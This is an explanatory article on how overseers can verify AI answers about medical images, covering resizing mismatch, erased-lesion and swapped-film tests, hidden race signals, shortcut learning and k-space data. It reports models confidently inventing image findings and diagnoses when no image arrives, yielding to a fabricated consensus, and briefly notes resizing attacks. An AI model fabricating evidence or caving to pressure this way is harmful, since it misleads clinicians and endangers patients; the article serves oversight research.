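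The experiments on chest X-rays and skin photographs used real model errors. In both, a model wrote the explanations to fit a diagnosis that a classifier had already chosen. Kayser and colleagues trained their model to write each explanation from the image and the predicted finding, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for the skin classifier's label. Such text tends to support the answer whether or not it is right, which is one reason to expect text to cause more overreliance than heatmaps. A system that wrote its observations before choosing a diagnosis might have a different effect.

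In the 2022 experiment with boxes and example films, three radiologists created the explanations to resemble those of a good AI system. Designers can learn from the results how physicians respond to a box, but not whether a box drawn by a real model would have exposed that model's error.

AI can also miss disease, which leaves less for an explanation to highlight. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. A heatmap that marks evidence for cancer could make this worse, because a blank area might discourage radiologists from looking there.

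### What the readers knew about the model's input

Input mismatch could have contributed to many of these errors, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. They vary the explanation, the correctness of the advice or the clinician's experience, and compare the decisions. Clinicians are rarely told how preprocessing changed the image before it reached the model.

In Kayser's experiment, for example, the classifier reduced each film to feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and both the heatmap and the text came from those maps. The doctors judged the film itself. When they accepted a wrong description of a shadow, their decisions can't tell us whether the model had lost the detail that would have ruled the description out, or had the detail and misread it.

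In the skin experiment, the classifier and GPT-4V each processed the photograph separately, while participants could enlarge it with a magnifier. A participant might have confirmed a feature that GPT-4V had detected and the classifier had not, and nothing in the interface would have shown this.

One reader study restricted what clinicians could see. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions without any patient information, using cropped images that imitated the output of software that finds lesions on a mammogram. This brought their view closer to what a classifier of single lesions would receive. But all four radiologists read the crops, so the improvement in the title can't be attributed to the restricted view. To measure the effect of input mismatch,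 a study would need to keep the advice and explanation the same while showing some clinicians the original image, others the exact model input, and a third group both.

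## What can be checked when the model sees less than the person?

To confirm an availability claim, an overseer must find the cited evidence in the model's input. With current services, a developer can often save this input for the overseer. Anthropic recommends resizing images before uploading them, because the developer then has the same image Claude receives, apart from an empty margin of up to 27 pixels at the bottom and right. Resizing before upload is safer than shrinking a copy afterwards, since two programs can shrink an image to the same size and still produce different pixel values.

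OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows developers an image's dimensions after resizing. In its example, an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels would take 35,344 patches at GPT-5.6's "original" level of detail, which is over the limit. At the "high" level, the image shrinks to 2,500 patches, or about 1,600 pixels a side, so each pixel the model receives replaces about 14 original ones. Such settings can affect accuracy. In tests reported in OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% of 1,730 academic questions correctly with "low" detail and 79.0% with automatic detail.

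### Where detail gets lost

Schild and de Melo distinguish three sources of failure in vision-language models. The first is shrinking images that exceed the token limit. The second is cutting the image into patches, or into larger tiles that some models process alongside a small overview. This can split a small object between two pieces. The third is what they call attention dilution, where a large image produces many tokens and the language model may give too little weight to the few that matter.

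Only shrinking removes detail from the model's input. If the problem were a badly placed patch boundary or attention dilution, an overseer would still find the detail in the input. The availability claim would be true, but the model might have used the evidence poorly.

To separate these causes, Schild and de Melo added white margins to the pictures and also enlarged them by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail. The models had different weaknesses. Pixtral, an open model, kept 89% of its correct answers on average when the images were enlarged, but only about half when white margins made them unusually long or tall. Attention dilution has the weakest support of the three causes, because margins added in one direction do more harm but produce fewer tokens.

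Many errors disappeared when the picture changed in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Llama 3.2 got about half of the questions wrong with the original images, but it got only 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version. Some of the new correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the model had many tries at each question. Even so, an overseer can't conclude from a wrong answer that the model's input lacked the evidence.

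### How a person misjudges the image's clarity

A blurred photograph can look much worse to a person than it is for the model. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They added blur or noise and recorded whether each of eleven open models gave the answer in the picture ("eagle") or the expected one ("parrot"). For each model they fitted the equation

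log-odds of the answer in the picture = a log τ − bπ + c.

Here τ is the clarity of the picture, which is 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of width σ pixels. π is the strength of the model's expectation, found by asking it the same question without a picture, and c is a constant. The weight a shows how much clarity affects the answer.

Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side. When Vankadaru and DuTell degraded the full-size pictures, the clarity weights for these models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, so the degradation hardly mattered. When they applied the same levels of blur and noise at each model's input size, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33.

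The difference comes from shrinking the photograph. If the software reduces it from 1,344 pixels wide to 336, a factor of four, a blur 4 pixels wide in the photograph is only 1 pixel wide in the model's input. By the formula above, clarity is 1/17 at full size but 1/2 at the model's input size. Averaging 16 pixels into one also cuts independent random noise to a quarter.

An overseer judging the full-size photograph would think that the model had faced a much harder picture than it did, and might excuse a wrong answer. If instead the model's input is blurred and the overseer has the sharp original, the overseer will just as easily assume that the model had a clear view. Vankadaru and DuTell advise researchers to state the amount of degradation in model-input pixels.

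Clearer pictures also made picture-based answers more likely in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But clarity is a poor guide to any single answer, since in the open models, clarity and the strength of the expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation. Sharpening the unexpected object or cropping the picture to it never clearly raised the share of picture-based answers in those models.

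### When no image arrives

The most extreme input mismatch is a missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages.

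When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model could therefore return a cancer diagnosis with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The models also kept 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without the images, partly by chance. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing. But GPT-5.1 did better than chance on five-choice questions about microscope images. It was right 44% of the time without the images and 61.5% with them, whereas guessing would give 20%. The wording of the questions evidently contained a good deal of information.

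Researchers trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, to test how well it could answer from the wording alone. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how people wrote the questions and answers, so its scores don't show that it could diagnose patients without an X-ray. Yet its written justifications were comparable to the reference ones, and some were indistinguishable from them.

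A convincing description is therefore no evidence that the model received an image. An overseer who has the real X-ray may find that a mirage matches it, because mirages describe what is typical for the question and many patients have typical findings.

### Blank images and missing lesions

The newest models do much better when the image is plainly useless. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When shown a uniform grey picture and asked about a finding, none reported the finding and all asked for a better image. This test was easier than the one with no images because the instructions explicitly allowed models to ask for a better image.

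A harder test removes only the evidence. Gurram and colleagues used software to replace a lesion in an image with plausible tissue, leaving the rest unchanged. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. If an answer depends on the lesion, it should change after the first edit but not after the control.

| Image shown | How often the nine models reported the finding |
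|---|---|
| Lesion intact (original or control edit) | 82.9 to 88.8% |
| Lesion erased | 41.1 to 61.6% |
| Another image without a lesion, unedited | 9.0 to 30.9% |
| Uniform grey | 0% |

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1%). The sample is small, but even the lower bound is far from zero. The models may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on an instrument in the picture. A model can therefore pass the blank-image test and still give an answer that doesn't depend on the lesion.

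Swapping the whole image leads to a similar conclusion. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest film showed a finding, then replaced the film with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. Three open vision-language models that did respond to the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A fourth, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" whatever the film showed. On a set of questions where every finding was present, a language model given no image scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three models that used the film.

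### Can the system catch the problem itself?

A model's confidence does not reliably warn that it is missing something the person can see. In the experiment by Lotfinia and colleagues, models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the film that radiologists had marked than when it did not. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a related result from 60 medical exam questions. When the questioner invented a consensus against the model's diagnosis, the model gave in 94.4% of the time with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one. It had pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only four to six.

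A separate detector can reduce how often a model answers invalid inputs without expressing doubt. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that releases or withholds a model's answer. It checks for blank images, compares the question with parts of the image, and prompts the model to judge whether the question and image match. Miah and colleagues tested 14 models with four kinds of input: the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, and a black picture. Without the detector, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the invalid inputs without expressing doubt, and GPT-5.4 about 97%. These figures may be too high, because an honest description of the wrong image also counted as a failure. With the detector, the rate was between 8 and 10% for all 14 models.

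Sending another patient's film, a mistake a hospital might well make, was the hardest error for the detector to catch. For chest X-rays, comparing the question with the image distinguished the right film from another chest film no better than chance. An overseer could easily catch this mistake by comparing the saved model input with the patient's own film.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in models' internal activations. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise mirage-like responses, which stay nearly the same when the image is removed. When given the difference between two matched responses, the best probes identified the mirage-like one 92% of the time in one model and 77% in another. When given single responses, simple linear probes reached 72% and 61% in the same models.

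An overseer normally has only one response to check, and can't inspect the activations of a closed commercial model. The labels are also uncertain, since a model may read the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from something like a false image inside the model, but they leave the causal test to later work.

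### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to ordinary training, which gives a model only a limited reason to use the image. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, then at best

loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the correct answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" nine times out of ten. The uncertainty without the image is then only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Reading every image perfectly would improve the loss by at most 0.47 bits per question. Ordinary training also includes no blank or mismatched images, so it never rewards the model for declining.

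Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained open models on each question four times, with its own image, a blank one, and two kinds of wrong image. The models had to answer when given the question's own image and decline otherwise. Across ten models, the share of invalid inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training one of the models to refuse unanswerable text questions, without using the wrong images, left its rate at 77%.

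Most of the remaining failures were on wrong images of the same kind as the correct one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model studied most closely, the mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for these wrong images. The model also became more cautious with valid images, failing to answer 14.8% of them, up from 2.6%. An overseer would see fewer invented descriptions but would have to handle more cases alone.

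Training on edited images can also teach a model something too narrow. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with erased lesions, and in the main test it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as still present. But on unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than it had before this training. A later version that also learned from unedited images did better than two of three leading models on frames from a hospital new to it.

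### What the model input can prove

The model's input limits what the model could have used, but doesn't show what it did use. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a task that needs no medical knowledge. They showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked for the matching grid of numbers. GPT-5 mini got 97% of the 6 by 6 grids entirely right, but none of the 9 by 9 grids. The images were 512 pixels wide, so each square in the larger grid was still about 57 pixels across, which a person could easily see.

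The researchers then examined the vision encoder of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The encoder converts an image into numbers for the language model. On a grid of 12 by 12 squares, the full model named 35% of the colours correctly, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing among three. Yet a small network trained on the encoder's output recovered every square even in a 32 by 32 grid, so the detail was still present after resizing and encoding, though the model's answers didn't reflect it.

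This shows that a detail's presence in the model input isn't enough to conclude that the answer reflects it. It doesn't prove that the language model could have read the encoder's output as easily as a network trained for the purpose, and newer models may cope with larger grids. The answer can also be right when the detail played no part, as happened with the erased lesions, so an intervention test is still needed to show that the model used the detail.

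Another reason for the overseer to inspect the resized copy is that an attacker can use resizing to show a model content that a person looking at the full-size image doesn't see.

One saved image may not show everything the model received. The commercial models in Gurram's experiment could enlarge part of the image or adjust its contrast up to three times before answering. In that case, an overseer needs a log of every image that entered the model, in order and after all preprocessing. The log would also show whether an upload failed or the model received another patient's film.

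The log should record which image each crop was taken from. Suppose a model first receives a chest film shrunk to 417 by 512 pixels and then requests a closer view of the right upper lung. If the software cuts a region 500 pixels wide from the original film, each pixel in the new image covers 0.14 mm instead of 0.84 mm, and the nodule's edge may become visible. An overseer who had checked only the first image would then wrongly reject the claim that the model could see the edge. If the software enlarges the shrunken copy instead, the new image has more pixels but no more detail, and the overseer would be right to reject the claim.

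## What can be checked when the model uses features people do not notice?

An overseer with a complete log can look at exactly what the model received, but may still not notice some of the patterns the model responds to. Researchers have found such patterns by changing images in controlled ways and comparing how people and models react.

### Fine detail in mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave ten radiologists the same 720 breast screening exams. For each reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five trained networks judged every exam at every level.

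The blur weakened fine patterns more than coarse ones. A pattern with f cycles per millimetre of breast kept this fraction of its contrast:

exp(−f² / 2f₀²), where f₀ sets the severity.

If f₀ is one cycle per millimetre, stripes 2 mm apart keep 88% of their contrast, those 1 mm apart keep 61%, and those 0.5 mm apart keep 14%.

No radiologist read an exam twice, so most combinations of reader, exam and blur were missing. To fill the gaps, the team fitted the equation

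log-odds of a verdict of cancer = b + μ + γ + ν,

where b stands for the type of lesion, μ for the exam, ν for the reader's habits and γ for the effect of the blur on that type of lesion. If blur changes γ for the networks but not for the radiologists, the two depend on different detail.

Blur made both radiologists and networks worse on microcalcifications, the tiny white specks that can signal cancer. On soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at telling cancers from other cases. Pooling the two types of lesion would have hidden this difference.

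Seven radiologists then marked up to three of the most suspicious areas on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the fine detail that affected the networks was therefore in parts of the breast the radiologists had not marked.

A network's score can fall on blurred images because it was using the lost detail or because it had never seen a blurred image. To distinguish these causes, Makino and colleagues also trained networks on blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, these networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary, and the earlier fall came mainly from the unfamiliar blur. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly,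 so the lost detail did help identify cancers.

Two network designs gave the same pattern, but the exams included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. The experiment also can't show whether the detail outside the marked areas was a shortcut or a sign of disease.

A feature people do not notice could be a sign of disease. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed mammograms to 34 radiologists for half a second each. Some came from women who had no visible cancer at the time but developed it within three years. At two of the four strengths tested, filtering out coarse patterns made the radiologists better at telling these mammograms from those of women who stayed healthy. The other two strengths lowered overall performance. Still, an overseer can't assume that a network is wrong to use fine detail far from any lesion.

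### A patient's race in an X-ray

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also did well on images from hospitals that were not in their training data.

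The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65.

The team then degraded the images. Networks trained on X-rays with the coarse patterns filtered out still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the pictures as X-rays. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, so the usual reduction to 224 pixels preserves this information, though it can erase a nodule's edge. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were better than chance.

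The information was also spread widely across the film. In most cases, one ninth of the film gave almost the same performance as the whole. When the team covered the regions that saliency maps had marked, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The team could not identify any feature that explained the result.

The way hospitals take chest X-rays may partly explain how models predict race from them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view contribute a great deal to race prediction. The view is the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. Staff often X-ray very sick patients from front to back, in bed, and others from back to front, standing. If the share of each view differs between racial groups, the view is a clue to race.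 An overseer may recognise the view without thinking of it as a clue to race.

This can only be a partial explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the films came from one hospital location or one type of equipment.

A network trained to predict race shows that the information is available, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it. To see how much race information a disease network retains, Sutariya and Petersen trained one on eleven disease labels, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal features. The classifier's AUROC was 0.639 on films from the same collection and 0.623 on films from another hospital. Both figures are far below those for networks trained on race itself, though the two teams selected their films differently.

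Cropping the films to a box around the lungs reduced race prediction at the other hospital to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis (0.738, against 0.742 without cropping). It didn't reduce race prediction on films from the original collection. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered race prediction at the other hospital further, to 0.566, but diagnosis there fell to 0.696. An overseer who knows that the software crops to the lungs therefore can't conclude that the model has no information about race.

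Researchers still disagree about whether disease models use this information. Gichoya and colleagues believe they appear to, because earlier work found that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients. But Sutariya and Petersen point to later work in which such gaps tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Disease models in that work also encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) similarly notes that being able to predict a patient's demographic group from a tissue slide shows only that a clinical model could use that information, not that it does.

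### Why a clean-looking map can't rule a feature out

Suppose a heatmap for a pneumonia classifier marks only an infected patch of lung. This doesn't show that the patient's race played no part, because both the lung and the areas that the map leaves blank carry information about race. The map would give the overseer some basis for ruling out a feature that sits in one place, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

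A small calculation shows how a map can hide a feature of this kind. In networks that average their final feature maps, the score is a constant plus the average of the map's cells. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has 50 in the cell over the infection and 1 in each of the other 48 cells. The average is 98/49 = 2. Suppose also that 1 unit in every cell, including the one over the infection, comes from a pattern linked to race that runs through the whole film. That pattern adds 1 to the score, as much as the infection does. But the 48 cells look blank on the screen because each has only 2% of the peak value.

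An overseer can't fix this by looking harder, since a classifier that ignored race could produce a map that looks just as clean.

Adebayo and colleagues could test such inferences because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. Although they were studying explanations, they used an intervention test to establish what each model relied on, adding the text tag, stripes or background blur to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the feature if adding it moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with it, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

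In the team's dog-breed experiment, only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw scores for concepts named in advance clearly rejected the faulty models. Those scores work only for distinctive features, and they did not reveal reliance on the blurred background when the researchers tested for blur by name.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and computing the map for the class associated with that feature. This is practical for a hospital tag, but it doesn't narrow the choice of images when the feature is race, because every film contains it.

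### Examples that match for the wrong reason

Explaining an answer by showing similar examples runs into the same problem. A ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares patches of a new image with stored patches from its training images, called prototypes. It might classify a bird by matching its head to that of another bird of the same species. The explanation is the pair of patches, and it makes sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to the person.

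The network measures likeness between lists of numbers. If d is the distance between the lists for two patches, their similarity is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.

A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The formula does not require patches separated by a small distance to look alike to a person.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this with JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. They heavily compressed the training images of 100 of 200 bird species, so the traces became a clue to the species. Three networks scored 80 to 82% on test images compressed in the same way, but 45 to 50% on the original test images, which look nearly the same to a person. In the examples the team examined, removing the compression also changed which prototypes matched best.

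An overseer shown two birds' heads would see a good match and could not tell that compression had contributed to it. The same could happen in a hospital if most films of one disease came from a source that compresses its images more. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was about 75 to 78% on both sets of test images. This remedy works well, but a developer has to suspect that compression is a problem before trying it.

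The team also added noise too faint for people to see, designed to move a match to a different part of the bird. In one case, the prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach, while the network still named the right species. The team could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 93% of the images they tried on one network and 99.5% on another. Such noise is unlikely to arise by accident, so the compression result matters more for ordinary use.

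### Shortcuts that inspection exposed

People have found shortcuts by looking at explanations when the shortcut was a visible object. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way other groups had in the first months of the pandemic. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any consistent difference between the sources as a shortcut.

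Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the film. The team also trained image generators to make films without COVID-19 look like films with it, and the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, as one would hope, but they often added or removed the letters too.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the suspicion these results raised by swapping the letters between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the film without the disease, enough to raise a probability of 1% to more than 99.9%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost all had a smaller effect.

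The networks lost half their performance on films from other hospitals, which also suggested that they relied on a shortcut. But networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the film's view at new hospitals, so a model that uses those as shortcuts could do well there too.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a similar fault in PubMedCLIP, a model that turns medical images into lists of numbers for other classifiers to use. They used a method that marks which parts of two images make the model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 films, it marked written annotations. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the films without the disease that came from the same collection as the COVID-19 films.

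People could detect these shortcuts because the letters and annotations were visible in the images they inspected and sat in small areas that a map could mark. People could also recognise them and knew that they had nothing to do with the lungs. The maps had to be fine enough to show such details. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently marked the lower lungs and the edge of the heart, while finer gradient maps also marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

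Some hidden features meet only the first condition. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined networks that predicted race from heart MRI scans, and the explanations mainly highlighted areas outside the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart tested that location without requiring anyone to recognise a feature there, and it reduced the accuracy of race prediction almost to chance. Networks trained to outline the heart were still biased when trained on cropped images, but less so.

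### An explanation in terms of detail

A different kind of explanation can expose a feature that a heatmap can't show. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple system for spotting faulty products, which scores each image by its squared distance from images of good products. Heatmaps attributed most of the score to the actual defects and some to the background. When the team split the score by how fine the image detail was, they found that the background part came mostly from very fine patterns.

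A two-pixel example shows why this helps. Suppose the pixels differ from the normal image by +1 and −1, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A heatmap assigns 1 to each pixel. The same difference has a coarse part, (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, and a fine part, (1 + 1)/√2 = √2. Their squares, 0 and 2, also add up to 2, but unlike the heatmap, they show that all of the squared distance comes from fine detail.

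This explanation predicted a failure. When the team switched to a resizing method that smooths the image properly, the fine patterns disappeared and the system went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%. Image quality had improved, so an inspector viewing the pictures would have had no reason to expect more errors.

Computers can also compare maps in ways that people can't. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease can learn shortcuts based on sex and race from brain scans. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), by the same group, says this evidence came from comparing the disease classifier's maps with maps for predicting sex or race. The two maps can agree even if neither looks suspicious. But someone has to choose which attribute to compare, so the method can expose a suspected shortcut but can't rule out others.

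### Tests that don't depend on looking

An intervention test can show that a model relies on a feature even if people cannot see that feature. The conclusions the test supports depend on what the tester changes.

| Test | What the tester does | What a clear effect establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes fine or coarse detail | The output depends on detail of that size | Which structure carries the detail |
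| Covering | Hides part of the image | The output depends on that part | Which property of that part matters |
| Swapping | Exchanges one suspected feature | The output depends on that feature | Whether there are other shortcuts |
| Subgroup test | Compares errors between groups of patients | The errors fall unevenly | Why they do |
| Erasure | Removes information about an attribute from the model's internal features | The output depends on that information | Whether it is a shortcut or real biology |

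What filtering or covering parts of an image can show depends on whether the tester retrains the model. Running the same model on altered images tests what that model uses, although the alteration itself may cause errors. If the tester instead trains a new model on the altered images, the result shows what information is left in them. The experiments with blurred mammograms included both tests, whereas the race experiments with filtered films only trained new models.

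*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of covering test on chest films with five findings. For every finding, networks trained on whole films did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs left. New networks trained on films without the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Predictions from only the patient's birth year and sex and the film's view reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those details don't explain the whole result.

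Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate, such as fluid that collects around them or an enlarged heart between them. The networks did much better when the team kept everything in a box around the lungs instead of only the area within their exact outline. The test therefore showed that the networks used areas beyond the outline, but a radiologist would have to judge how much of that use was a shortcut.

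Covering part of an image can also provide evidence that a whole region contains little a model could use. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, in eye photographs. New networks scored 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden, depending on the shape of the cover, which is close to chance. They scored up to 0.78 with only the disc visible. This is good evidence that the rest of those photographs contained little to use, at least for that type of network. It doesn't show what the networks use within the disc, and the team found signs of a possible shortcut in the same collection.

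Subgroup tests are useful because a hospital can run them without access to the model's internals. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared classifiers built on nine public chest X-ray models. For at least 12 of 13 findings, the rate of false alarms differed by race, but AUROC never differed significantly.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that in one group two healthy patients score 0.1 and 0.2 and a sick patient scores 0.5, while in another group two healthy patients score 0.3 and 0.4 and a sick patient scores 0.7. The ranking is perfect within each group, but a shared cut-off of 0.35 produces no false alarms in the first group and one in the second.

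A difference in false alarms is a reason to re-examine the cut-off, but it doesn't prove that a model recognised anyone's race. The difference was about as large for classifiers built on a network with random weights (0.093) as for those built on networks trained with reports that named the patient's race (0.102).

Erasure comes closest to testing whether a disease prediction uses a patient's age, sex or race. To test for age, for example, the tester removes the information that lets a linear classifier read age from the model's internal features, then measures how much less accurate the disease prediction becomes. A loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because many diseases become more common with age and the same features may describe both. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) therefore adds matched comparisons and a baseline for how much loss to expect anyway. If accuracy doesn't fall, the prediction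 may still have used age, because this kind of erasure guarantees only that a linear classifier can't read it, and a more complex classifier might still be able to.

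## How do people check an answer when they cannot perceive the input?

A person can at least look at the mammograms and chest films that contain hidden patterns. Some models work on data that nobody can read, such as the raw measurements of an MRI scanner. Similarly, blind people who ask an AI system about a photograph cannot see it. These overseers can still check answers, but only against something other than the model's input.

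### Measurements that nobody can read

An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and each measurement combines signals from the whole slice. The measurements fill a grid called k-space, which describes the slice as a mixture of broad and fine wave patterns. Software then turns the grid into an image with an inverse Fourier transform.

A row of four pixels shows why people can't read k-space. If pixel n has brightness xₙ, then measurement k is

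Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/4), with n and k running from 0 to 3.

Pixels with brightnesses of 6, 2, 2 and 2 give measurements of 12, 4, 4 and 4. If the bright spot moves to the third pixel, the measurements become 12, −4, 4 and −4. No single measurement corresponds to the spot, and moving it changes only the signs of two measurements. In a real scan, each measurement has a size and a phase (an angle), and the phases carry much of the information about where things are.

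A complete grid of k-space data, the MRI scanner's own measurements, holds the same information as the image it produces, as long as the image keeps its phase. The two inputs then differ only in how a person perceives them. But the stored images that doctors use normally leave out the phase, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classification, Regression and Segmentation directly from k-Space in Cardiac MRI*. A model that works on k-space data can therefore have evidence that the radiologist lacks.

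Li and colleagues trained a model to tell people with a weakly pumping heart from healthy people. It was right 68.6% of the time using k-space, while a similar model using images was right 78.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For a broader group of heart conditions, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 75.4% and 76.5%.

In *No Image, No Problem* (Zhang, Kafali and colleagues, 2026), a model given a quarter of k-space detected coronary artery disease with an AUROC of 0.737, while the better of two image models scored 0.708 with complete images. Both teams computed their k-space from stored images and added an artificial phase, so it held no more information about the patient than the images did. The gain must therefore come from the training or from chance. Chance is plausible because about 7% of the people in the data had the disease, which would mean only about 74 cases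 among the 1,000 people in the test.

Real measurements also contain noise and scanner imperfections that computed ones lack, according to *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026). In *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*, Yen, Singhal and colleagues (2024) used recorded scanner data from knees, brains and prostates. Their software chose which measurements to take next, and a classifier then used them to detect disease. On six of eight tasks, the classifier with 8% of k-space performed within 2% of one that used all of it.

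A radiologist could not reliably check those answers on a picture made from the same 8%. Yen and colleagues cite a reconstruction challenge in which signs of disease began to go missing from the images at 12.5%. The classifier does form a kind of picture, however, by filtering the k-space data and applying an inverse Fourier transform, and it passes the result to an ordinary image network. *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point about this line of research in general. A developer could show the overseer this intermediate picture, though it may be too poor to read.

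CT scanners produce a different kind of unreadable data. They send X-rays through the body from many angles, and each detector reading gives the total absorption along one line. Stacking the readings by angle gives a sinogram. A small dense object at distance r from the centre traces the curve

s = r cos(θ − φ),

where θ is the viewing angle, φ is the object's direction from the centre and s is its position on the detector. Every bone and blood vessel adds its own curve, and all of them overlap.

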